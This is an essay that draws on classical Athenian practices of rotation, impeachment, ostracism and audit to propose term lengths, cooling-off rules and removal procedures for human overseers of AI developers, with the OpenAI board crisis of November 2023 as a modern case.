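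Experience in office was probably spread less evenly than the average suggests. Only volunteers entered the draw, and Hansen allows that a small group may have entered for a different post every second year. Many citizens knew how the system worked, but Hansen thinks Athens never had more than about twenty active politicians at one time.

Lanni and Vermeule (2013), in *Precautionary Constitutionalism in Ancient Athens*, count selection by lot, rotation and shared office among the precautions that lasted, and judge ostracism and the challenge for illegality to be failures. Rotation lasted partly because the Athenians did not require it for every position.

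### Generals and treasurers who stayed

The ten generals could be re-elected without limit, which gave them time to learn their work. The Assembly had once chosen one from each tribe, but by Aristotle's time it chose them from all the citizens, so a tribe with two good commanders could supply both.

Phocion, who commanded Athenian forces for much of the fourth century, served as general forty-five times, according to Plutarch (*Life of Phocion* 8), though he never attended the election and opposed the people more than anyone else did. Plutarch admired Phocion and wrote some four centuries later, so the story may be exaggerated. Still, generals evidently did not have to flatter the voters to serve for a long time. Pritchard reports that on average two of each year's ten generals faced impeachment in the fourth century, so even a general with a long career was never secure.

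Finance went the same way around the middle of the century. The Assembly elected the managers of the theoric fund, which paid for citizens to attend festivals, and they gradually took over much else. Aeschines complained about this in a speech of 330, excerpted in Carawan's *Aischines’ Liability in the Crown Case*. He said they had controlled the comptroller's office, the receivers and the dockyards, built the naval arsenal and repaired the roads, until they ran "nearly the whole financial administration of the city". He blamed the people's trust in Eubulus, the politician who dominated the fund in the 350s and 340s.

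Aeschines had a reason to exaggerate the managers' powers. Demosthenes had been one of them, and Aeschines wanted to show that he had too much to account for to receive a public honour before his audit. But the jurors had lived under the arrangement and could have recognised a false description of it. The comptroller recorded payments to the treasury, so managers who controlled both his office and the building work were supervising the record of their own spending. Aeschines also mentioned a law of Hegemon that had since reduced their powers, which suggests that other Athenians shared his worry.

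After Eubulus, Lycurgus directed the city's finances for about twelve years from 338. On the usual reading of an ancient biography, a law limited the treasurer to four years, but Lycurgus stayed in control by serving one term himself and then having friends elected, in whose names he carried on. Hansen thinks that they held the post of financial manager that the broken stone from the Agora revealed. Burke (1985), in *Lycurgan Finances*, describes a "singular revival" of the economy in those years. Lycurgus deserves some of the credit, but Athens was also in an uneasy peace with Macedon and fighting fewer expensive wars.

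### Experts whom the city owned

Athenian treasurers served for a year and took what they had learned with them when they left. The Athenians partly solved this problem by buying public slaves, who stayed on as officials changed. Ismard (2014) argues in *The Single Body of the City* that public slaves were the only bureaucracy Greek cities ever had.

Public slaves looked after the Athenian archive and found documents for officials. In 353/2 the Athenians told a slave named Eucles to list everything in the bronze store on the Acropolis, and in 329/8 another, Telophilus, drew up building accounts for the sanctuary at Eleusis. Slaves also recorded what the generals spent on campaign. The Assembly or the Council sometimes chose a slave for a particular job by a show of hands, so citizens must have known who was good at what.

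These slaves checked the officials they served. A new treasurer worked beside someone who had seen many earlier treasurers' accounts, and Demosthenes implied in one speech that Athenians would turn to the public slaves if they suspected an official of enriching himself. Hunt (2016), in *Paulin Ismard*, reports that Ismard's later book on the subject put the number of public slaves at 1,000 to 2,000. Many were not experts. Several hundred, perhaps as many as a thousand at one time, were archers who kept order in the streets, and others worked on building sites.

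Attic Inscriptions Online's *Law on approvers (dokimastai) of silver coinage, 375/4 BC* translates an Athenian law, carved on stone, that sets out the duties of one kind of expert in detail. A public slave sat among the bankers' tables every day and tested silver coins. He gave back foreign coins that copied the Athenian design in good silver. If a coin had a core of bronze or lead, he cut it through to keep it from being spent again, and it became the sacred property of the Mother of the Gods. His judgement on coins was binding on citizens, and a trader who refused a coin he had approved lost the goods he was selling that day.

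If the tester, who was a slave, did not turn up or did not test as the law required, officials gave him fifty lashes, and the law provided no hearing for him. Any qualified citizen could report an official who neglected his own duties under the law. The Council could then remove that official and fine him up to 500 drachmas, as much as a juror earned in a thousand days.

The law punished the tester for being absent or departing from procedure, but set no penalty for honest mistakes. His work was also easy to check, because once he had cut a coin, anyone at the table could see whether it was silver all the way through.

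Ismard concludes more broadly that the Athenians kept expertise from becoming a claim to rule by giving expert work to outsiders without political rights. *Paulin Ismard. Democracy's Slaves* (Jones 2018) quotes his verdict that slavery was "the price to be paid for direct democracy". Hunt thinks Ismard's contrast with modern politics is too sharp, because Athenian leaders did claim authority from knowledge. Thucydides shows Pericles using detailed figures on the city's money and manpower to support his arguments. Eubulus and Lycurgus also support Hunt's view, since both owed much of their influence to financial skill. Ismard's argument fits the clerks and coin testers well, but it does not explain the city's political leaders.

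The Athenian solution was stable because the city owned its experts, which no overseer of AI can or should do. The coin tester could not resign and go to work for the bankers whose coins he tested, but a technician at an AI testing institute can leave to join a developer. AI overseers can still copy the division of labour, in which permanent staff run the tests and keep the records while decision-makers come and go. That division also carries a risk, because temporary decision-makers depend on the staff for most of what they know. Ismard tells of a public slave in the Lycian city of Tlos, under Roman rule, who was whipped for making additions and deletions in the archive he kept. Free men who did similar work could also be hard to remove. Nicomachus, the alleged son of a public slave, transcribed the laws of Athens and overstayed his appointment. Azoulay and Ismard (2025), in *Nicomachus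 and the Servants of the City*, place him in a group of slaves and free men who served the city outside politics.

### Rotating auditors

Company auditing has the longest modern experience of rotation. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the partner who leads a listed company's audit to hand it over after five years, but the audit firm can keep the client indefinitely. Since 2016 European Union law has also required listed companies, banks and insurers to change the firm itself, normally after ten years, though governments may allow extensions. The American rule allows the kind of succession Lycurgus relied on, because the partner who takes over is a colleague with the same interest in keeping the client.

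Even a change of audit partner seems to improve audits. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found, using Chinese data, that auditors corrected companies' draft accounts more often in the outgoing partner's last year and the new partner's first. Outgoing partners probably made more corrections because they knew a successor would soon go over the same books.

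Changing the whole audit firm costs more. A new firm is more independent than the old one but knows less about the company. Italy introduced compulsory rotation in 1975, and Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that a new firm spent about a sixth more hours than normal on its first audit. The audited accounts were also of lower quality in the firm's first three years than later.

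A time limit also does little if the company picks the next auditor. Gujarat's old rules made plants change audit firms after three years, but false readings were still common. An AI developer that had to change verifiers every few years but could choose each replacement would be in much the same position, because it could let verifiers know that it would rehire lenient ones.

### Moving between developers and overseers

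People already move between AI companies and their overseers. Paul Christiano ran alignment research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit from which METR grew, and was a trustee of Anthropic's trust until April 2024, when he became head of AI safety at the American government's institute, now CAISI. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and then joined Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British institute. Rishi Sunak, who set up that institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. The field is small, so these moves are not evidence of favouritism.

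The general rules mostly restrict contact and leave people free to change jobs. Under American law, former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled personally, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. New officials normally stay out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year. The British committee that reviewed Sunak's new jobs advised him not to lobby the government for the companies until two years after he had left office. In most cases, a CAISI tester could still join a developer immediately after leaving, as long as someone else dealt with CAISI for the company.

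American bank examiners face a stricter rule, and their work is closer to that of an AI tester. A senior examiner who has spent at least two of the last twelve months in charge of examining a particular bank may not take a job there for a year after leaving the regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose two gaps for AI auditors, one before they join the overseer and one after they leave. The gap after leaving costs mainly money, since the overseer may have to pay people to wait. The gap before joining means losing knowledge, because a researcher who has been away from a leading company for two years may no longer know how it trains its models. Less would be lost by letting recruits start at once and keeping them away from their old employer, because they could still examine the other companies.

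Studies of other regulators disagree about how much the hope of a job distorts judgement. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and the patent office issued weaker patents as a result. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that, among lawyers who prosecuted accounting fraud for the American securities regulator, those who later left for private law firms had on the whole been tougher in their cases than those who stayed.

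The two results may fit together. A patent examiner helps a future employer by granting its patents, while a trial lawyer attracts one by winning cases. Much of the work at an AI testing institute resembles the lawyer's, because a tester who finds a dangerous flaw that the developer missed has shown the skill that a developer's safety team needs. Deciding whether the developer may release the model is more like the examiner's work. If that is right, a cooling-off period matters most for the people who approve releases, and an institute could place looser limits on where its testers work next.

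### How long an overseer should stay

Suppose a government institute has 100 technical posts and a newcomer needs three months to learn the job. With one-year terms, the institute has to find 100 qualified people every year, and they spend a quarter of their time learning the job. With four-year terms, it needs 25 people a year, and they spend about 6 per cent of their time learning.

| Length of term | New people needed each year | Time lost to learning |
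|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 25% |
| 2 years | 50 | 12.5% |
| 4 years | 25 | about 6% |
| 8 years | 12 or 13 | about 3% |

Lengthening terms from one year to four saves the equivalent of about 19 full-time staff. Doubling them to eight years saves only three more. The three months needed to learn the job are an assumption. If learning it took a year, four-year terms would lose a quarter of the staff's time, and one-year terms would leave nobody able to do the work.

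Finding enough qualified people is a bigger obstacle than the lost time. Over ten years, one-year terms would require 1,000 of them, compared with 250 for four-year terms.

Very short terms might also make capture worse. An Athenian market inspector went back to his farm or workshop when his year ended, but an AI tester's most obvious next employer is one of about five leading developers. One-year terms would send 100 testers a year to look for work there. If the institute paid every leaver's salary through a one-year cooling-off period, its wage bill would rise by a quarter with four-year terms and double with one-year terms.

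Four years is long enough for a tester to grow close to a company, but the institute can move testers between companies without replacing them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear power plants, has long done this with its resident inspectors, who can spend no more than seven years at one plant. With five developers and a change every year, a tester on a four-year term would never examine the same company twice. If each change took a month of learning, the total loss would be six months in 48, or 12.5 per cent. Changing every two years would cut the loss to about 8 per cent. That seems better, since two years gives a tester reasonable time to understand a company and little time to become loyal to it.

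Four-year terms with a move halfway through would keep most of the testers' skill while limiting familiarity. The institute might renew the best testers once, but whoever grants renewals has power over them. A tester who hopes for a second term may avoid findings that embarrass the institute's director or a minister. An independent panel, rather than the director, should therefore decide on renewals.

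The people who approve or block releases need a stricter rule because their favourable decisions are worth far more to a developer. They should sit as a board, serve one term of perhaps three years without renewal, and not work for developers for a period afterwards. Their terms should end at different times, so that a developer cannot wait for the whole board to change at once. They can serve shorter terms than the testers because they rely on permanent staff for the technical work, as Athenian officials relied on public slaves. Departing members should have no say in who replaces them, or an ambitious one could keep governing through friends, as Lycurgus did.

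## Removing an overseer before the term ends

An Athenian general serving for one year could lose a fleet in an afternoon, and an AI release board with a three-year term could approve several dangerous models before anyone replaced it. The Athenians could suspend a bad official by a show of hands before his term ended, or try him on a capital charge. In the fifth century BC they could also ostracize a man, which sent him abroad for ten years without accusing him of anything.

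### The vote on officials

At its main meeting in each of the Council's ten periods of duty, the Assembly voted on whether the officials were doing their jobs well, so each official faced the question at least every five weeks or so. According to Aristotle, a general whom the Assembly voted out went before a popular court. The jurors set the penalty if they convicted him, and he returned to his post if they acquitted him.

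The Assembly could act on suspicion because its vote only suspended an official's powers until a different body had heard his case. In 430 BC, after a plague and a second Spartan invasion, the Athenians removed Pericles from his command and a court fined him. Soon afterwards, having calmed down and found nobody better, they re-elected him.

The Assembly could also remove a whole board. In a speech against Theocrines, preserved among the works of Demosthenes, the speaker says the voters dismissed all the thesmothetai, the archons who organised the courts, because one of them had let his brother Theocrines meddle in their work. The others begged for their posts and promised to keep him away, and the Assembly gave the posts back. The speaker was attacking Theocrines and may have exaggerated Theocrines's part, but he evidently expected the jury to remember the vote.

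### Impeachment

Impeachment (*eisangelia*) was far more dangerous to the accused. Hyperides, a politician and speechwriter, recited its grounds in a speech of the early 320s. *Eisangelia and Euthyna* (Carawan 1987) traces how the list grew. Treason and plots against the democracy probably came first. Around 411 BC, the year of the first oligarchic coup, the Athenians seem to have specified that treason included betraying a city, a fleet or an army. They also made it an offence for a speaker to take money for giving the people bad advice.

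Any citizen could bring the charge. Until the middle of the fourth century the Assembly often tried the gravest cases itself, and Carawan finds strong signs of this in nine trials, all for treason. Afterwards the Assembly only debated the accusation and sent the case to a popular court, where conviction meant death. Carawan dates the change to about 361, while other historians put it nearer 355. The change helped defendants considerably, because jurors had sworn an oath to hear both sides and each side had a fixed time to speak, whereas a speaker in the Assembly had to make himself heard over a crowd.

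*Voluntary Exile and Eisangelia in Athens* (2019) notes that a significant share of defendants in impeachment cases left the country before trial because they expected to lose. Hansen believes that the court then sentenced them to death in their absence and commuted the sentence to exile. Impeachment therefore often worked as banishment, and it removed a man from power even when he never appeared in court.

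Accusers stretched the grounds for impeachment. Hyperides complained that two people had faced it for hiring out flute girls above the legal price. He also defended Lycophron, whose accusers presented an alleged adultery as a threat to the whole city. Kucharski (2026), in *How to Impeach in Classical Athens*, suspects that Hyperides made the flute-girl case sound sillier than it was in order to ridicule such prosecutions. The adultery charge is a clearer warning that a law listing offences against the state does little to restrain an accuser who can persuade the judges that almost anything is one.

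Historians disagree about how these cases began. In the traditional view, which Hansen's 1975 study made standard, the accuser first spoke in the Assembly or the Council. In 2021 Edward Harris and Alberto Esu argued that he instead began as in any other public prosecution, by summoning the accused and filing a written charge with the thesmothetai.

Kucharski defends the older view, mainly with evidence from Lycophron's speech. Lycophron recalls that while he was away, his relatives wrote to tell him what his opponents had alleged in the Assembly when they submitted the charge. If the law had required a summons, he would surely have complained that he never received one, and he did not. The speech survives only in fragments, but Kucharski points out that this passage was the obvious place for such a complaint. Kucharski's case is stronger, since no ancient text directly describes the procedure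 Harris and Esu propose. If he is right, an Athenian abroad could learn from a letter that the Assembly had already heard a capital charge against him.

The dispute also affects the statistics. Of about 130 impeachments that Hansen identified, only 17 would remain reliably attested on Harris's account.

### How often generals stood trial, and what fear did to them

The estimate that two of every ten generals faced impeachment in an average year depends on Hansen's broad definition of the procedure. Harris would classify many of those trials as audits or as cases that began with a denunciation. The generals would still have stood trial, so they would have faced nearly the same danger.

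If every general had faced that same risk of impeachment each term, one who served five terms would have had a two in three chance of being impeached at least once. Phocion, who served forty-five terms, would have had about one chance in 23,000 of escaping, yet historians know of no conviction before 318, four years after Athens lost its independence. The risk must have fallen mainly on generals whose campaigns went wrong. Convictions far outnumber acquittals among the trials with known outcomes, but ancient writers had more reason to record a conviction than an acquittal.

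The orator Demosthenes complained that every general stood trial for his life two or three times but none dared to risk death in battle even once. He was scolding the Athenians into fighting Philip of Macedon, so his figure is not a reliable count. Harris's *The Rule of Law and Military Organisation in the Greek Polis* makes a more careful case that fear damaged Athenian warfare, with the siege of Syracuse in Sicily as its main example. By the summer of 413 BC the siege was failing, and the general Demosthenes, a different man, wanted to take the army home. His colleague Nicias refused, partly because he expected speakers in Athens to accuse them of treason and bribery. He delayed the departure, an eclipse of the moon delayed it further, and the Syracusans destroyed the whole force.

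Nicias had good reason to fear punishment. In 424 the Athenians had punished three generals who returned from an earlier expedition to Sicily without conquering it. But one of them, Eurymedon, was serving beside Nicias in 413, and he sided with Demosthenes and was more willing than Nicias to go home, even though he had been fined himself.

Demosthenes had also once been afraid to return to Athens. After losing many of his men in Aetolia in 426 BC, he stayed away until he had won a victory that made it safe to go back. Fear probably made him more determined. Two stories are too few to settle whether the trials made generals timid or disciplined, but in both a commander with bad news put off facing the voters. Fear does not seem to have kept men from seeking the job, since the same names recur year after year, but it gave them a reason to hide or prolong a failure.

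### The trial of the Arginusae generals

In 406 BC, near the end of the Peloponnesian War, a Spartan fleet trapped the Athenian general Conon in the harbour of Mytilene. Athens manned every ship it could find, with slaves as well as citizens at the oars, and eight generals took the new fleet to rescue him. They won a battle near the Arginusae islands in which the Spartans lost more than seventy ships.

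Men were still clinging to the wrecks of about a dozen Athenian ships. The generals sailed towards Mytilene with most of the fleet and left forty-seven ships, under captains including Theramenes and Thrasybulus, to pick up the survivors. A storm broke, the rescue failed and many men drowned.

The main account of what followed is Xenophon's history of the period, *Hellenica*. The Assembly dismissed all the generals except Conon, who had not been in the battle. Of the eight who had fought, two stayed away from Athens and six came home, including Pericles, the son of the famous statesman. A politician first prosecuted one of the six, Erasinides, for keeping public money, and the court imprisoned him. The Council then imprisoned the other five and sent them to the Assembly.

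At the first meeting Theramenes attacked the generals for abandoning the shipwrecked and produced their letter home, in which they had blamed only the storm. The generals answered that if anyone was at fault, it was Theramenes and the other captains, but that they would not accuse those men falsely, since the storm had made a rescue impossible. Ship's pilots confirmed this. The Assembly seemed ready to release the generals on bail, but it was too dark to count hands, so the voters postponed the decision and asked the Council to propose a form of trial.

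A family festival fell between the two meetings. Xenophon writes that Theramenes's supporters used it to recruit people to come to the Assembly in mourning clothes with shaven heads, pretending to be relatives of the dead, and that they bribed a councillor, Callixenus, to bring the accusation. The Council adopted Callixenus's motion, which declared that the Athenians had already heard both sides and should now judge all the generals by a single vote. Each tribe would have two urns, one for guilty and one for not guilty, and the penalty would be death.

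One man told the Assembly that he had survived by floating on a meal tub, and that the drowning had begged him to report what the generals had done. Euryptolemus, a relative of Pericles, then tried to stop the motion with a challenge for illegality, which should have suspended it until a court had ruled. The crowd shouted that it was monstrous to prevent the people from doing whatever they wished. When another speaker proposed to try Euryptolemus and his supporters by the same vote as the generals, they withdrew the challenge. Some of the councillors presiding that day refused to put an unlawful motion to the vote, but all of them except Socrates gave in when the crowd threatened to prosecute them as well.

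According to Xenophon, Euryptolemus then suggested trying the generals either under a decree that threw those who wronged the people into a pit or under the law against traitors and temple robbers, as long as each man had his own trial. He said a day divided into three parts would be enough for the accusation, the defence and the vote. The existing proposal, to judge all the generals by a single vote, would condemn one who had himself needed rescue from a sinking ship. The Assembly first voted for separate trials, but after an objection it voted again and chose the single vote. It condemned all eight generals, and the city executed the six it had in custody.

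Xenophon writes that "the Athenians repented" not long afterwards and ordered proceedings against Callixenus and four others for deceiving the people. He says the accused escaped during a later political disturbance, and that Callixenus eventually returned to Athens, where everyone hated him and he starved to death. Carawan, in *The Trial of the Arginousai Generals and the Dawn of «Judicial Review»*, writes instead that the people condemned Callixenus for his part in the affair. The two accounts may refer to different stages, since the Assembly could vote against a man before a court tried him.

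Xenophon disliked what the crowd had done and wanted to show that the generals were innocent. The ancient historian Diodorus is kinder to Theramenes, and some modern scholars infer from Diodorus's account that the generals began the quarrel by blaming the captains. Kapellos (2019), in *Xenophon and Lysias on the Arginousai Trial*, still finds Xenophon broadly reliable on the procedure. Three years after the trial, Lysias prosecuted a member of the Thirty and cited the generals' executions as an example of proper severity. Dustin Gish takes this as a sign that Athenians saw nothing illegal in the executions, but Kapellos answers that Lysias left out the irregularities because they would have spoiled his argument.

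It is hard to say which law the Assembly broke. Carawan points out that Athens had no general statute guaranteeing every citizen a trial by jury. The generals had also spoken and called witnesses, though only briefly. But they did not get separate verdicts or the time a court would have allowed, and the people had no chance to reconsider before the executions.

Harris blames the trial for Athens' defeat. The city had lost eight commanders, and in 405 their successors let the Spartans capture almost the entire fleet at Aegospotami. Athens surrendered the following year. Harris probably overstates the connection, since one of the generals at Aegospotami was Conon, who was as experienced as any of the dead men. But Conon escaped with a few ships because he alone was ready for the attack, and more generals of his quality might have saved more of the fleet.

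### Ostracism

Athens could expel a man who had done nothing wrong. Each winter the Assembly decided by show of hands, without debate or proposed names, whether to hold an ostracism that year. If the majority voted yes, citizens came to the main square a few weeks later, each with a piece of broken pottery (*ostrakon*) on which he or somebody else had scratched a name.

*Pruning of the People* (Salamanca, 2023) quotes a description of ostracism by Philochorus, an Athenian historian of the third century BC. Officials fenced off the square and left ten entrances, one for each tribe. Voters handed in their sherds face down. If they handed in at least 6,000, the man with the most votes had ten days to settle his affairs and leave for ten years. He kept his citizenship, his property and the income from it.

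Historians once disputed whether the 6,000 votes had to name the same man, but most now take the figure as the minimum turnout. The man with the most votes was exiled, even without a majority. If 6,000 ballots were split almost evenly among three names, 2,001 votes could exile a man, about one for every thirty of the 60,000 citizens Athens may have had at its height.

Tridimas (2016), in *Conflict, democracy and voter choice*, lists ten reasonably certain cases, at the approximate dates below.

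| Date (BC) | Man exiled | What historians know of the case |
|---|---|---|
| 487 | Hipparchus | Had ties to the tyrants whom Athens drove out in 510 |
| 486 | Megacles | Also counted as a friend of the tyrants |
| 485 | Name unknown | The third friend of the tyrants in a row |
| 484 | Xanthippus | Father of Pericles; came home early and became general |
| 482 | Aristides | Opposed Themistocles's plan for a larger navy; also recalled early |
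| 471 | Megacles again | Probable rather than certain |
| 470 | Themistocles | Hero of the Persian war; later condemned for treason |
| 461 | Cimon | Rich commander who favoured Sparta |
| 442 | Thucydides, son of Melesias | Led the opposition to Pericles; not the historian |
| 416 | Hyperbolus | The last man exiled in this way |

Counts of ostracized Athenians range from nine to fifteen, according to Kuokkanen in *Ostracism, Inner Change and the Dynamics of Reintegration in Classical Athens*. Excavators have found about 10,500 of the sherds used as ballots, a few with comments. Voters called Megacles a lover of silver and complained about his horses and his new hairstyle. The law set no grounds for ostracism, so voters decided for themselves what counted as a reason.

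Tridimas explains why the Athenians seldom used ostracism. Suppose that 40 per cent of the voters want to exile A, 35 per cent want to exile B and 25 per cent want to exile C. If an ostracism takes place, A will be exiled. B's enemies, if they value A, will therefore vote against holding one. The result of that first vote then depends on C's enemies, who have no chance of exiling C. A politician who urged his followers to call for an ostracism also risked being exiled himself.

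Plutarch describes the last Athenian ostracism in a passage translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Subverting Institutions to Avoid Banishment* (2019). The two leading politicians, Nicias and Alcibiades, expected one of them to be ostracized, so they joined forces and turned their followers against Hyperbolus, who was ostracized instead. Plutarch writes that the people took the result as an insult to the practice and gave it up. They never repealed the law, and in Aristotle's day the Assembly still voted every year against holding an ostracism.

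Lanni and Vermeule argue that ostracism worsened the risks of tyranny and domination that it was supposed to reduce. Exiling one of two rivals left the other stronger, as the career of Pericles shows. The exiles of Cimon and Thucydides removed his two strongest opponents, and afterwards nobody in Athens could match his influence.

Kirshner (2016), in *Legitimate Opposition, Ostracism, and the Law of Democracy in Ancient Athens*, defends ostracism as a curb on power that did not depend on who held it. Cimon had a vast fortune, fed his neighbours from his own estates and had close relations with Sparta, while Pericles had less money and led by persuading voters. Kirshner accepts that some Athenians voted out of spite or rivalry, but points to three safeguards: a secret ballot, a high turnout and a pause between the two votes. Heftner (2012), in *Rechts- und Verfassungsinstrumente als Mittel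 der Konfliktbewältigung in der athenischen Demokratie*, adds that the threat of ostracism was enough to restrain quarrels among leading politicians.

Kirshner makes the stronger case about Pericles, since the voters who kept him in power also removed him in 430. His argument fits Hyperbolus's exile less well, because it protected the two most powerful men in the city. The safeguards could stop a small faction from exiling someone, but not two large factions acting together.

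Constant, who attacked a proposal to bring ostracism to France in 1802, thought it was a crime to exile anyone a court had not convicted. His objection is much weaker if the person only has to leave an office. An AI overseer who steps down with a year's pay and no finding of fault keeps their home, family and reputation. Removal without blame might be appropriate for an overseer who has become too close to a developer without breaking a rule.

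### OpenAI's board, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the board's six members made the decision: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; the technology executive Adam D'Angelo; the policy researcher Helen Toner; and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. The other two members were Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman. The board's announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did.

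The four had the legal power to dismiss Altman. Brockman resigned the same day, and investors and staff pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. On Sunday night the board replaced its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft announced it would hire Altman and Brockman. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part. The employees admired Altman, but many also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, which his dismissal had put in doubt.

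Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not made removal necessary. Altman then regained a seat on the board.

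The overseers were therefore the ones who lost their posts for good. Nobody outside the board had formal power to dismiss them, since its members chose their own colleagues and successors. The employees and Microsoft didn't need that power because they could take the company's work elsewhere, which would have left the board with little to supervise.

Athens had a similar failure with Alcibiades. In 415 it recalled him from the Sicilian expedition to stand trial for mocking sacred rites. He escaped on the way home and advised the Spartans, and the Athenians condemned him to death in his absence. Four years later the crews of the Athenian fleet at Samos elected him general because they believed he could bring them Persian money. The city eventually took him back. His crimes were far graver than anything OpenAI's board alleged, but Athens and the board had each removed a man whom the people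 they depended on wanted to follow.

OpenAI has since restructured, and under the terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted in October 2025, the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. The company's board can dismiss the chief executive. Most of the nonprofit's directors can also sit on the company's board, as Altman did when the new structure took effect, so most of them could be judging themselves in a vote to replace that board. The nonprofit's directors still choose their own successors, so an outsider who thought one of them had betrayed the mission would have to persuade the nonprofit's board or an attorney general to act.

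These arrangements make the legal chain of command clearer, but they do not stop several hundred employees from leaving for a company with enough computers to employ them. If the same safety rules applied to a model wherever its developers worked, they would at least not escape those rules by moving.

### Grounds, votes and replacements

An honest mistake is a poor ground for removing an AI overseer. Suppose a release board approves a model and learns a month later that the model can help plan attacks, an ability the tests missed. The board has Nicias's problem, because recalling the model would show that the approval was wrong. If members can lose their posts for a wrong approval, they have a reason to wait for more evidence while people go on using the model. Concealing a finding, hiding a financial tie or refusing to examine a model would be better grounds, and lay judges could often assess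 them from documents.

The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking verifiers' licences is closer to the Athenian habit of punishing bad results. The rule makes an exception for a verifier that had warned of the problem, and this exception would do the most good if regulators also applied it to flaws that the verifier found and reported after certifying the model.

The power to suspend should need fewer votes than the power to punish. A simple majority of the appointing body could suspend an overseer, and a separate panel could then decide on removal by two-thirds. A higher threshold would not have helped OpenAI, because the four directors who acted were already two-thirds of the board of six. They lacked a public case, so employees had only a sentence about candour to weigh against what they knew of their leader. An Athenian accuser had to state his charge to hundreds of people, who could at least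 weigh it. A board that suspends someone should publish the charge at once and show the panel any evidence it must keep secret.

Regular votes on whether to keep an overseer would spare critics the awkwardness of asking for one. Athens voted on its officials ten times a year whether or not anyone had complained, so holding a vote did not imply an accusation. Ten would be too many for an AI overseer, who might block a popular model one week and face a vote the next. Two a year would leave more time for anger over a decision to fade. Nobody who profits from releases should vote, including the developer's employees and shareholders.

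Each member of a board needs a separate hearing. After the battle of Arginusae, a single vote condemned the generals together for failing to rescue shipwrecked sailors, although one of them had been waiting for rescue himself. Removing a whole release board at once could likewise punish a member who voted against releasing the model. Boards should record each member's vote and reasons when they make a decision, because members will overstate their earlier doubts after a disaster. A joint suspension may still be sensible if the whole board has let a developer draft its reports.

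An overseer under suspicion should lose the power to approve models at once, but any lasting penalty, such as a ban from the profession, should wait for the hearing and an appeal. The Athenians were able to give Pericles his command back because, unlike the six generals, he had not been executed. A developer that wanted a strict overseer out of the way temporarily would benefit from a suspension even if the overseer were later acquitted. If the panel has not decided within perhaps thirty days, the overseer should therefore return automatically. Accusers would then have to assemble their evidence before they acted.

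The accusers should have no say in who replaces a removed overseer. Athens drew reserves for many posts at the same time as the officials, so the men who had an official removed could not choose his successor. OpenAI's board had no such plan and went through two interim chief executives in three days. A release board could appoint two reserves at the start of each term, put them through the same entry check as its members and keep them briefed on every pending model. Until a reserve took over, existing restrictions would stay in force and the board would approve nothing new, so a developer could not use the vacancy to release a model.

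## Auditing overseers when they leave office

Most Athenian officials served out their year without being removed, and each then had to pass an end-of-term audit (*euthynai*), which examined first the public money he had handled and then the rest of his conduct. Impeachment required an accuser, but the audit was automatic, so it covered even popular officials whom nobody had thought of accusing.

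Hardly any post was exempt from audit. In his speech *Against Ctesiphon* (available in English on Perseus), Aeschines said that audits covered even priests and priestesses, whose job was to pray, and the trierarchs, rich men who each paid much of the cost of running a warship. The whole Council of Five Hundred was audited too, and even the Areopagus, the city's most revered court, had to file accounts. Aeschines had a motive to make the audit look universal, because he was attacking a decree in honour of a man who had not yet passed one. But many of the jurors must have been audited themselves and would have noticed an invention.

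An official who had handled no public money still had to file a statement in words set by law: "I have neither received nor spent any public funds." This was a definite claim, and anyone who could show that he had taken a single drachma could prove it false.

### The money accounts

By Aristotle's day the Athenians chose ten auditors (*logistai*) and ten assistants by lot. Aristotle writes that everyone who had held office submitted accounts to them. *Auditing in the Athenian state of the golden age* (Costouros, 1978) reconstructs the procedure in more detail.

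1. The official handed in his account in person, declared that he was giving up his post, and waited for a summons.
2. The auditors compared his figures with the decrees and other papers in the Council's archive. They had thirty days from the end of his term.
3. They brought him before a popular court, and could do so even if they had found nothing wrong.
4. A herald asked who wished to accuse him. The assistants read out any charges, the official answered them, and the jurors voted.

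An official's account recorded his receipts and spending. Gwatkin explains in *The Legal Arguments in Aischines' Against Ktesiphon and Demosthenes' On the Crown* that an official failed his audit if he had received more than he could show he had spent or was passing on to his successor. Gwatkin suspects that the auditors mainly checked spending, because an auditor's oath that survives from one country district mentions only what the official had spent. An official who left a payment out of his account might therefore have had a fair chance of keeping the money, unless whoever had paid him came forward.

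Officials whom jurors convicted of embezzlement or bribery had to pay ten times the amount they had taken. For a lesser offence, which Aristotle's translator calls unfair dealing, they paid only the amount the jury assessed, but it doubled if they had not paid by the ninth of the Council's ten periods of duty.

Ten auditors cannot have examined every account closely. If the year's 1,200 officials, including councillors, all left office at about the same time, the auditors had to audit forty men a day. Boards of ten probably submitted their accounts together, and many men had only the standard statement to file, so the real load was lighter, but most audits must still have been quick.

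### Complaints about everything else

For three days after an official passed the court's audit of his accounts, anyone could bring a complaint against him over a private or public wrong. Complaints went to one of the examiners (*euthynoi*), whom the Athenians drew by lot, one from each tribe, with two assessors each. Aristotle describes the examiner sitting at market hours by the statue of his tribe's hero. The complainant wrote on a whitened tablet his own name, the official's name, the offence and the penalty he thought fitting.

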